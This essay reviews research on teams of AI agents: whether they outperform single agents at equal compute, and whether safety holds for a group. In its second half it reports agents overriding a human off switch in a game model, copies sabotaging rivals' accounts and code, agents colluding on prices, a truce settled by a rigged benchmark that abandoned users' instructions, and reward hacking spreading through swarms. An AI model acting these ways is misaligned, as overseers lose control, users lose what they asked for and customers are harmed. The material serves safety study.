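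Even a modest speed-up would fit Drexler's account of where self-improvement happens, because METR measured the progress of a company in which people and models together produce the next model. The finding fits less well with the version of his theory in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), which says that human researchers would still have to turn the services' insights into anything new, and that automating every part of AI research would be nobody's first choice. Anthropic has not automated every part, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Genewein and colleagues are less sure about self-improvement loops in general, because experiments take time, factories cannot make better chips arbitrarily fast, and developers may run out of reliable ways to tell whether a new model is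 better.

Going by METR's estimate, most of the recent change in pace seems to come from the laboratory's models. Its staff may still be indispensable, and the estimate does not show how fast the models would improve without them. But these are general models, not the varied, specialised tools Drexler had in mind. If people keep handing research tasks to one family of models, his distributed loop could come to resemble the self-improving agent he argued against, with the laboratory's computers and procedures as its scaffold.

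## Do groups of AI models outperform a single model?

A laboratory that delegates its research to one family of models must still choose whether to give a task to a single copy or a team. To compare the two fairly, as in a test for patchwork AGI, researchers must give the single copy as much computing power as the entire team. They usually measure this in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

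### Voting among copies

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority vote can be much more reliable than any of the voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his assumptions. The group chooses between a right and a wrong option, every voter is right with the same probability, which is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent. Adding voters, while keeping the number odd, then makes the majority more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right with probability

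0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

Eleven voters reach about 75 per cent, and 101 reach about 98.

If the voters are copies of one model that always err together, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time however many voters there are. Most cases will fall between this and full independence. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model in which the voters are all right or all wrong together with probability ρ, and vote independently the rest of the time. With ρ at 0.5, the majority of eleven voters is right about 68 per cent of the time, and adding more voters cannot raise this above 80 per cent.

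Agents can make the same mistakes without communicating. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but they may still have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same concepts. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 copies of one model started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

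Adding more votes can lower accuracy, because voting strengthens whatever answer the copies already tend to give. Suppose each copy is right 90 per cent of the time on half the questions and 30 per cent of the time on the other half, which are misleading. Its average is 60 per cent. A majority vote of three copies averages 59 per cent, a vote of eleven 54 per cent, and a very large vote 50 per cent, because it gets every straightforward question right and every misleading one wrong.

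### Six kinds of task, one budget

Most teams of agents divide up the work, exchange messages and check results rather than just vote. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025) is the broadest comparison of such teams with single agents. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It gave every arrangement the same tools and prompts, and matched the average number of reasoning tokens.

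One arrangement was a single agent and the other four were teams. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the members debate with one another. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct contact between members. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's success rate, averaged over models.

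| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average effect of using a team was −0.3 per cent, but the effect varied enormously between tasks. In the financial task, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and an orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and ran out of budget before it had looked widely enough. In the Minecraft task, making a stone wall requires looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. A team assigned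 the recipe to one agent and an inventory check to another, and spent much of its budget on messages about these two steps, though both took almost no effort.

Kim, Gu and their co-authors also looked for a general rule, using a statistical model in which the benefit of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's success rate in standardised units. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45 per cent. Above that level, adding agents tends to lower performance, because there is less room for improvement but the overhead of coordination remains.

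The 45 per cent figure is much less certain than it looks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be far from 45. The 260 results also come from only six sets of tasks, and after accounting for this, Kim, Gu and colleagues treat the interaction behind the ceiling as indicating a direction rather than as a confirmed effect. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 pairings of model and task, though each pairing had only 20 problems. Office tasks are an exception in the table, because a team helped even though the single agent already succeeded 63 per cent of the time.

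In the same study, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These factors are estimates, based on the records of each run, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Failure rates differed far less: 53 per cent of tasks for single agents, 63 per cent for independent teams and 54 per cent for centralised ones. On average, then, an orchestrator's checking brought a team's failure rate back to about that of a single agent. Independent teams were also a poor test of Condorcet's theorem, because the final step did not count votes or compare the answers.

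The full statistical model accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in results it had not seen. A simpler version, which uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, accounts for 36 per cent, so the measures of coordination add very little. The full model is better at ranking arrangements and picked the best one in 87 per cent of the cases held back for testing, but those cases came from the same six kinds of task.

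### What a message leaves out

In April 2026, Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a theoretical reason to expect one agent to win at equal compute. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that members of a team write after reading C. If I(Y; X) measures how much X reveals about Y, then

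I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

By the data processing inequality, messages M written from C cannot contain information about the answer that C lacks. A single agent that has C can do at least as well as the team, because it could write the same messages itself and then decide as the team's last member would. The lowest error rate achievable from C is therefore never higher than the lowest achievable from M. Similarly, a doctor with a patient's whole file can do at least as well as one who has only a colleague's summary, because she could write the summary herself and ignore the rest.

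The argument assumes an ideal reader. Real models overlook things in long or confusing documents, and a model that in effect reads only a degraded version of C may learn less from it than from good messages. Several agents that each read one chapter carefully could therefore outperform one agent that skims the book. The argument also assumes that a single agent is allowed to see everything, which is false if a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent hold facts their owners keep private.

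A deeper limitation is that the inequality does not account for the work of drawing conclusions from information. The statement of a mathematical problem determines the answer and so contains all the information about it, but finding the answer may still take years. The inequality therefore does not settle whether one long attempt or ten short ones would be a better use of the same effort.

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on questions that require a chain of several facts, such as the population of the town where a film's director was born. They compared single agents with five kinds of team, using four models and budgets from 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens. With 1,000 tokens, single agents averaged 41.8 per cent and debate, the best kind of team, averaged 38.8. With 10,000, the scores were nearly equal, at 42.6 per cent for single agents and 42.3 for the best kind of team. Teams clearly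 outperformed single agents only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

With the strongest model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate scored 47.0 per cent on the harder set of questions with 5,000 tokens, against the single agent's 41.9. But a short instruction to consider several interpretations before answering raised the single agent to 45.5, so most of debate's lead had come from making the model reason more. Systems with the same token limit also did not always use the same number of tokens. In one test with a smaller Gemini model and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent wrote fewer than 300 tokens of visible reasoning on average, while a team that worked in sequence wrote around 500.

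To test the exception for models that read poorly, Tran and Kiela damaged the text that one model received. The single agent did better than the team when they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, but worse when they replaced 70 per cent. The single agent also did better when they instead added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which is closer to what happens in ordinary work.

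The theory from Liu and colleagues shows how lost information and shared errors combine. Suppose agents vote yes or no in groups of three, a supervisor takes the majority of each group, and supervisors report to higher supervisors in the same way. If the agents are only slightly better than chance, err independently and communicate perfectly, each layer multiplies their margin over chance by 1.5. If the three votes a supervisor reads are copies of a single vote half the time, the factor falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25. If one message in ten also arrives reversed, the factor falls to 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The hierarchy is then no more accurate than a single agent, and if messages were slightly less reliable, each added layer would bring the result closer to chance.

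A fixed budget raises the bar further, because every extra agent leaves less for the others. Suppose one agent's margin over chance grows as its budget to the power β, and organising N agents multiplies their margin by N to the power s. If N agents share a budget B equally, the team's margin is proportional to

(B/N)^β × N^s = B^β × N^(s−β)

It grows with N only if s is greater than β. Models that make good use of extra thinking time have a high β, so training models to reason for longer weakens the case for splitting a budget among several models. Liu and colleagues have tested the theory only in simulations that share its assumptions, so the formula is useful for thinking about the trade-off but can't yet be relied on to predict it.

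### Teams that win at equal compute

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, May 2026) did find an advantage for teams. The researchers gave 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions to Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, and compared methods that used up to about 20 times the computing time of a single answer. Their estimates of computing time included the time a chip spends moving the model's weights out of memory.

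A single step-by-step answer from the model was right 64.3 per cent of the time. Asking the model ten times and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency, raised this to 68.7 per cent. Four copies of the model that debated each other reached 70.0 per cent. The best method, a mixture of agents, reached 71.4 per cent. In this method, five copies each write an answer, read all five answers and write improved ones. They repeat the process, and then one last copy writes the final answer.

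Of the total gain of 7.1 points, 4.4 therefore came from asking the same model more often and 2.7 from letting the copies read each other's work. The 2.7-point gain is small enough to treat cautiously, because with 1,000 questions each score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, although comparing methods on the same questions should make the difference between them more precise. The score of 71.4 is also the highest from many configurations, and reporting the highest score favours methods with more settings to vary.

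This result does not contradict the data processing inequality, since every copy in the mixture could also read the original question. It probably differs from Tran and Kiela's result because their models were trained to reason at length, so a single agent could turn extra tokens into better answers. Llama 3.1 could not do this well. It did worse when Wunderlich and his co-authors had it criticise and revise its own answer than when it made only one attempt. Having another model read the answer, even an identical copy, may help most when a model is bad at correcting itself.

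### With a customer on the line

None of these tests involved a person who changes their mind or asks for something the rules forbid. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (October 2026) compared a single agent with a team on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with a language model playing the customer. The single agent talked to the customer, read the company's policy and changed the database. The team split these jobs among an orchestrator, a policy adviser and a database agent, all running on the same model.

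The team did worse than the single model in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business and roughly tied in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points (confidence interval 12 to 44). In the worst case, a model solved 91 per cent of telephone problems alone but only 11 per cent as a team, which ran out of budget in two thirds of the conversations. In the two combinations clearly below the 45 per cent ceiling, where a team ought to help, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. When Yang and Shi removed the budget limit, the team at best matched the single model, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

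Much of this may reflect a badly designed team. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, so it ordered actions with tools that did not exist or gave details the tools could not accept. When ordered to change records, the database agent did exactly what the order said only a quarter of the time. Showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised this to 72 per cent in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this change. They also used small and mid-sized models. Their results are good evidence against splitting up a conversation in this way, but weaker evidence against teams with better access to shared information.

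They could not determine whether stronger models gain less from teamwork. Plotting a team's gain against the single agent's score is misleading, because the gain is the team's score minus the single agent's. A lucky run by the single agent raises its score and lowers the gain, so the chart slopes downwards even if ability has no effect on the gain. To avoid this, they measured each model's ability in the other two businesses. The estimated slope was still negative, but too uncertain to rule out either a steep decline or none.

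### Forty-five bug hunters

Teams of AI agents seem well suited to searching for security flaws in software, because agents can look in different places and one agent's failure does not spoil another's work. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer and could post on a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

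The team of agents, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million. Agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. However, the separate agents were told to look only in the core of each project, and about half of the flaws the team found were elsewhere. Within the core code, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token.

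The team's freedom to search anywhere could thus explain much of its lead. To isolate the effect of coordination, Anthropic would need separate agents with the same freedom, which this comparison lacked. There are signs that working together mattered too, since members built tools for themselves and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so a company that wants to find as many as possible has reason to run both. The choice of model also made a large difference, as a team of the same design running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

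Anthropic then tried a project whose parts depend on one another. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some teams received only a general instruction to work together, some received set roles such as programmer and play tester, and some had a chief executive who assigned the work. How the teams were organized made little difference. All the games were bad, with unplayable speeds and incomprehensible screens.

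Results differed much more between models than between organisation charts. Programmers on a shared project propose each change separately, and someone then merges it into the common version. In teams of 80, agents running on two older models proposed about 900 changes per team, but most were never merged because they conflicted with others. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes. This fits Epoch AI's prediction that skill at teamwork would come increasingly from training and less from the instructions around the model.

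A third experiment tested whether a team can combine what its members know. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and the full set favoured the right one. A single agent with every fact chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 trials, while groups running on the other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent.

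A coin toss would have done better than those groups. They settled on what everyone already believed, as human groups often do in the same test, and the decisive facts either never came up or carried too little weight. This is Condorcet's theorem with a shared misleading cause, and it also shows how far a team can fall below the limit set by the data processing inequality. The information was all present in the group, and a better model got most of it out without any change to the rules of discussion. (Anthropic's experiments on price-fixing and on agents with conflicting orders concern harm more than skill.)

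### A debate inside one model

A single model may get some of the benefits of a group. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) collected the reasoning that models wrote while working on 8,262 problems and had another model label it. Their co-authors include James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who also argue that the next leap in intelligence will be social.

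The reasoning of models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, contained questions followed by answers, changes of perspective and attempts to reconcile opposing views much more often than that of comparable models without such training. R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to include a question and an answer to it, after adjusting for length. All these patterns were more common in R1's reasoning on harder problems. On a chemistry question, R1 generated a possible reaction and then an objection to it, whereas the ordinary model went straight on to a wrong answer.

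The team tested whether such talk helps by altering a smaller model while it played an arithmetic game. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. The team strengthened a pattern of internal activity that tends to appear with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". This raised the model's accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while suppressing the pattern instead lowered it to 23.8 per cent.

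This is strong evidence that the pattern affects reasoning, but less clear evidence that the model reasons as a society. The altered model also checked its results much more often, and a person working alone can say "oh, wait" before checking a sum. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern also helped, but only by about 4 points more than strengthening an unrelated one. The voices that the labelling model identified might be one reasoner's habits described in social terms.

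In another experiment, small models rewarded only for correct answers began to question themselves more, and those first trained on dialogues improved faster than those first trained on monologues. This way of reasoning gives a model some of the variety of a debate, but every "participant" can read the whole record, no messages get lost, and nobody has to divide the budget in advance. The findings of Kim, Lai and colleagues support Evans's view that good reasoning resembles an argument between people. They also suggest that training can move the argument inside a single model, where a test of that model would detect its benefits.

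### Organisation, model or computing power?

The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, would object that most of these experiments used the wrong kind of team. They argue that scientific breakthroughs usually come from groups whose members think differently, because such groups explore more possibilities and don't agree too soon. For decades, most doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and only a few dissenters kept pursuing the correct idea that bacteria caused them. Copies of one model with different job titles differ little in how they think.

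The objection is fair, and it would explain why the groups of four converged on the wrong answer. But Singer and Garzino Demo rely on the history of human science and on mathematical models of groups, and the little direct evidence from mixed AI teams is discouraging. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 such teams on web research. Those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, and those without one gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member. Finding facts on the web is very different from discovering the cause of a disease, so diversity may still matter more in open-ended research.

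The same experiments bear on Ngo's argument that the orchestrator would have to be the most general agent in a network. Strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. If that held for less familiar tasks, a network's skill would lie mainly with its workers. But the experiments used web research tasks, which may be easy to assign.

Mathematics shows that a large team needs to be able to divide its work and recognise good results in order to benefit from its size. A long proof divides into intermediate results, each with an exact statement, so one agent can use another's result without knowing how it was proved. If the agents write their proofs in a language that a proof-checking program can read, they don't have to judge whether each other's proofs are correct. Finding the right intermediate results is much harder to divide, because a plausible plan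 may fail only after months of work. Large teams are therefore likely to help more with writing out and checking a known proof than with finding the idea for a new one.

Most of the gains in financial analysis seem to come from organisation, as the work split into separate lines of research and the single agent had a similar budget. Organisation would also account for gains wherever no single agent is allowed to see all the facts. On multiple-choice questions, most of the improvement came from computing power, since repeated attempts by one model achieved more than half of it. In step-by-step planning and the customer service tests, splitting the work mostly made the model worse at what it could already do.

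Changing the model can change a group's performance even when its organisation stays the same. In the test with separate facts, replacing one model with another raised a group's success rate from at most 36 per cent to about 85 per cent, with the same number of agents and the same voting rules. A company that tested such a group and then upgraded its model would have to test the group again.

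## Can a system be dangerous when each of its parts is safe?

The composition of safety is the question of whether a system made of safe parts is itself safe. The answer determines whether a company that has tested every model it uses also needs to test them as a group.

A group does not always share the safety properties of its members, so each property needs its own argument. If no agent in a group can reach the internet, the group cannot reach it either. But if one agent holds the first half of a password and another holds the second half, together they have the password, though neither has it alone. In the purchasing office, every order followed the rules, yet the price kept drifting upwards. A system can also be safe when one of its parts is not, since a dangerous drafting model may do no harm behind a strict enough checker.

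Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents can be hard to monitor even if each agent is easy to monitor. He gives corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, as another property that a group can lack even if its agents have it. There is a mathematical result for this case.

### Two agents and one off switch

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) builds on an earlier model of a single agent that can act immediately, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. The agent's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. Suppose it estimates that an action is equally likely to leave the person 10 points better off or 8 points worse off. Acting is worth 1 point on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because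 the person knows which case it is and will stop the bad action. An agent that trusts the person's judgment therefore has a reason to wait.

People make mistakes, so the model lets the person approve an action of value u with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−u/β))

A larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the person approves an action worth 1 only 73 per cent of the time. If the agent's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is willing to wait exactly when

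|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

An agent that is confident enough about the value of its action would rather not risk the person's error.

Now suppose two agents each control one advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the profit is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1. The table gives each agent's expected profit, with agent 1's first.

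| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible on its own. If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), and the same is true of agent 2 if agent 1 scraps its campaign. But if agent 2 launches, agent 1 does better by launching too. If it waited, the manager might run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2 reasons the same way, so the only stable outcome is that both override the manager.

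When agent 2 launches, agent 1's own campaign changes the profit by 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂, or 0.4(u₁ − u₂). Agent 1 expects this change to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. It would wait only if the expected change were at most half the variance, or 0.32 / 2 = 0.16, so it does not wait.

If the joint profit were u₁ + u₂, the other campaign would not affect this calculation. Agrawal and his co-authors prove that corrigibility then composes for any number of agents. They call this case knife-edge because a fixed bonus for running both campaigns can make composition fail. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign is corrigible alone, but a bonus of 0.15 raises that to 0.55, above the limit of 0.5. The term fits the guarantee, but groups need not be as fragile as it suggests. An agent that expected only 0.2 would still wait with a bonus of up to 0.3.

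The result also depends on the manager making mistakes, because a manager who never erred would always pick the best option left open, so waiting would be at least as good as anything else, whatever the other agent did. In the model, the agents choose simultaneously and without talking to each other, and the paper notes that communication could make things better or worse. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had already studied narrower cases in which suitable beliefs keep agents willing to ask for supervision.

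Distrust can produce the same failure. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two nations whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. In their illustrative payoffs, each nation gets 6 if both systems wait for human guidance and 3 if both act at once. If only one system acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system therefore does best by matching what it expects the other to do. If each expects the other to act, both can end up with 3, although each would have deferred to people if it had been alone. Neither can then do better by changing only its own choice.

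### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents by what the agents want and what people want from them. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. The classification excludes dangers that a single AI system could pose in much the same way.

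Anthropic's experiments of August 2026 produced something close to each. In one, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Frequent requests may help an agent if the others make few, but not if they all make many. If the agents wanted all the jobs done, this was miscoordination. If each cared only about its own jobs, it was closer to conflict. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but says its success would depend on their instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

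The pricing experiment put three to eight agents in a market where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, the cheapest seller gets all the customers, so sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, because competing sellers would also match, at a price near cost. The harm to customers depends on how far above cost the shared price stays. If it stays high, customers are harmed even though every agent does what its owner asked, because none of the agents works for the customers.

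To study conflict between agents, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model incompatible tasks. Each copy had to rewrite a program on a shared machine in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

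Each model had 120 four-hour runs. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked the others out or the agents never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents apologised in notes, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in.

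A truce between agents is better than sabotage, but it isn't always what their users would have chosen. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up their users' instructions, so the agents settled among themselves a question that was for their users to decide.

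### The same model, alone and in an organisation

Agents can also do harm when they are cooperating on a task and have no rival. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model. They built 12 tasks in which unethical choices could bring better business results.

Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on conduct that US regulators had punished, such as discriminatory lending by a bank that wanted higher profits. The other two tasks went to a software team. The first was to recommend news articles that would get the most views, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. The second was to decide which intensive-care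 patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

With the model Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. For the consultancy, ethics meant keeping to the principles that Anthropic trains its models to follow. Single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of that gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

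The records suggest two causes. First, managers split each task into narrow pieces, and an agent told to project revenue or search the web rarely considered whether the plan was ethical. A single agent working on the whole problem always considered this. Second, agents who raised concerns had little effect. In the consultancy, their colleagues ignored them and then left them off later emails. In the software team, one agent had written a balanced way of ranking news, yet approved a colleague's strategy that maximised misinformation. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may make agents less careful, because each assumes that ethics is someone else's job.

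The researchers repeated the comparison with a newer model, Opus 4.5. The table shows how much lower the organisations scored on ethics than the single agents did, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams in two settings. In the third, the news task, it made both more ethical by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Testing only the single agent would have shown the improvement in that task, but not that teams still did worse.

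The team found no general gap for two OpenAI models. One scored low on ethics both alone and in a group, and the other could not follow the email format well enough to run an organisation. Varying size, roles and reporting lines across 90 consultancies had little effect, and no structure removed the problem. The tasks were designed to create temptation, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how often ordinary teams misbehave.

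### One mistake, many agents

A correlated failure occurs when many agents fail in the same way at once because they share a model, training or environment. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each of which fails on one day in a hundred. It will average one failure a day, whether or not the failures are linked. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more agents fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If the agents always fail together, all 100 fail on one day in a hundred. A small repair crew could cope with the independent failures but not with 100 at once, and a test of one agent would give the same failure rate in both cases.

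Anthropic's agents behaved alike when they played a repeated game in which each could cooperate with the others or betray them. They settled on the same strategy and then all betrayed one another at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less uniformly, because they would have more varied histories and come from more than one company, but still more uniformly than people.

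Anderson distinguishes two ways many agents could suddenly turn bad without any of them having had a hidden plan. They might all meet the same trigger in a shared environment, such as a laboratory's code repository, or one agent might start behaving badly and the others might pick up the behavior from it. He recommends monitoring a group with a model from a different model family from the agents, since a copy could go wrong for the same reason they do.

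There is now good experimental evidence that cheating can spread between AI agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, or earning the reward for a task without doing the task properly. The agents had to write code to pass a faulty automatic test. Their instructions forbade them to get round the test but allowed them to report it. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), in one experiment 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over several rounds after a single violation was planted. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread.

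How many other agents each agent can see affects how far cheating spreads through a group. Bakker (2026), in *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely*, ran groups of 32 coding agents on a hard optimisation problem and varied only this number. When every agent saw all the others, one agent's trick for fooling the local scoring program spread to nearly all of them in all four runs, and more than 90 per cent of the resulting gains vanished on a separate test. When each agent saw only three or six others, the trick failed to spread in 12 of 13 runs, and the groups kept making real progress for longer. The runs were few because each was expensive, but the difference is large and every run used the same model.

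*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that cheating also spread from agents built on small models to more capable ones through shared code, memory and written plans. On hard tasks, the cheating could grow stronger along a chain of agents even after the agent that started it had left, because the code gained more persuasive justifications as it passed between agents.

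### When restraint loses

A population of agents can also get worse without any agent changing its behaviour. In an example from *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026), a hundred fishing boats leave a harbour, and 90 turn back when a radio message warns of whales. The other ten carry on and come home with a full catch. Fewer captains may turn back at the next warning.

They fear the same for AI agents, which will trade and compete with others with different values or none. People have laws, reputations and customs that make restraint less of a disadvantage, while agents so far have little like this. Bariach and Law use the term "unruly swarms" for populations whose interactions produce behaviour that developers could not predict from aligning each agent separately.

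This pressure could be strong. Suppose both groups of captains spend their profits on new boats, and the ratio of unrestrained to restrained boats grows by a factor of 1.2 each season. If the ratio starts at 1 to 9, it is 1.2ᵗ / 9 after t seasons. After 12 seasons the harbour is split almost evenly, although no captain has changed their mind. A fine large enough to cancel the extra profit would stop the shift without changing how any captain feels about whales.

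Besides competition, the argument requires that some agents are unrestrained to begin with, and that whoever deploys agents responds to success by using more of the kind that succeeded. Bariach and Law are probably right about the first condition, since some developers will be careless and some users malicious. The second depends on what buyers can see, because a customer who finds out that an agent cheats may drop it, and selection would then favour honesty. The research on transmissible cheating suggests that this cannot be taken for granted, because orchestrators sometimes favoured agents that cheated, even when the orchestrators did not cheat themselves.

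Attempts to remove rogue groups can also exert selection pressure. Anderson argues that any process that shuts down some of these groups and misses others will leave behind the more persistent and better hidden ones. This is more speculative than the harbour argument because it assumes that later groups inherit some of the survivors' behaviour.

### Are these faults of the models?

One reply is that the parts were not safe to begin with. In a forum discussion titled *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us*, a commenter says that each of the agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026 cared more about reaching its goal than about whether it broke the law. On this view, the attack can be explained without any group dynamic, and the remedy is to build models with better aims.

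Several of the experiments support this. Mythos 5 almost always reached a truce where older models fought on, and Opus 4.5 nearly removed the ethics gap in two of three settings. In Vaid's study, Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. A tendency to copy cheating colleagues is a fault in a model, and developers can evidently train much of it away. Baronchelli (2026) says in *Who governs the swarm?* that asking whether a single model behaves well still matters but is "the wrong size" for a world of interacting agents. That seems to underrate the question, given how much the choice of model changed these results.

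But even if a fault lies in the model, testing the model alone may not reveal it. An agent that cheats 4 per cent of the time among honest colleagues, but 94 per cent of the time after seeing a cheat accepted, will look fairly safe if it is tested only among honest colleagues. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents that drift into collusion, which audits of single agents cannot detect. A developer who accepts the commenter's diagnosis therefore still has to test models in groups, including groups where something has already gone wrong.

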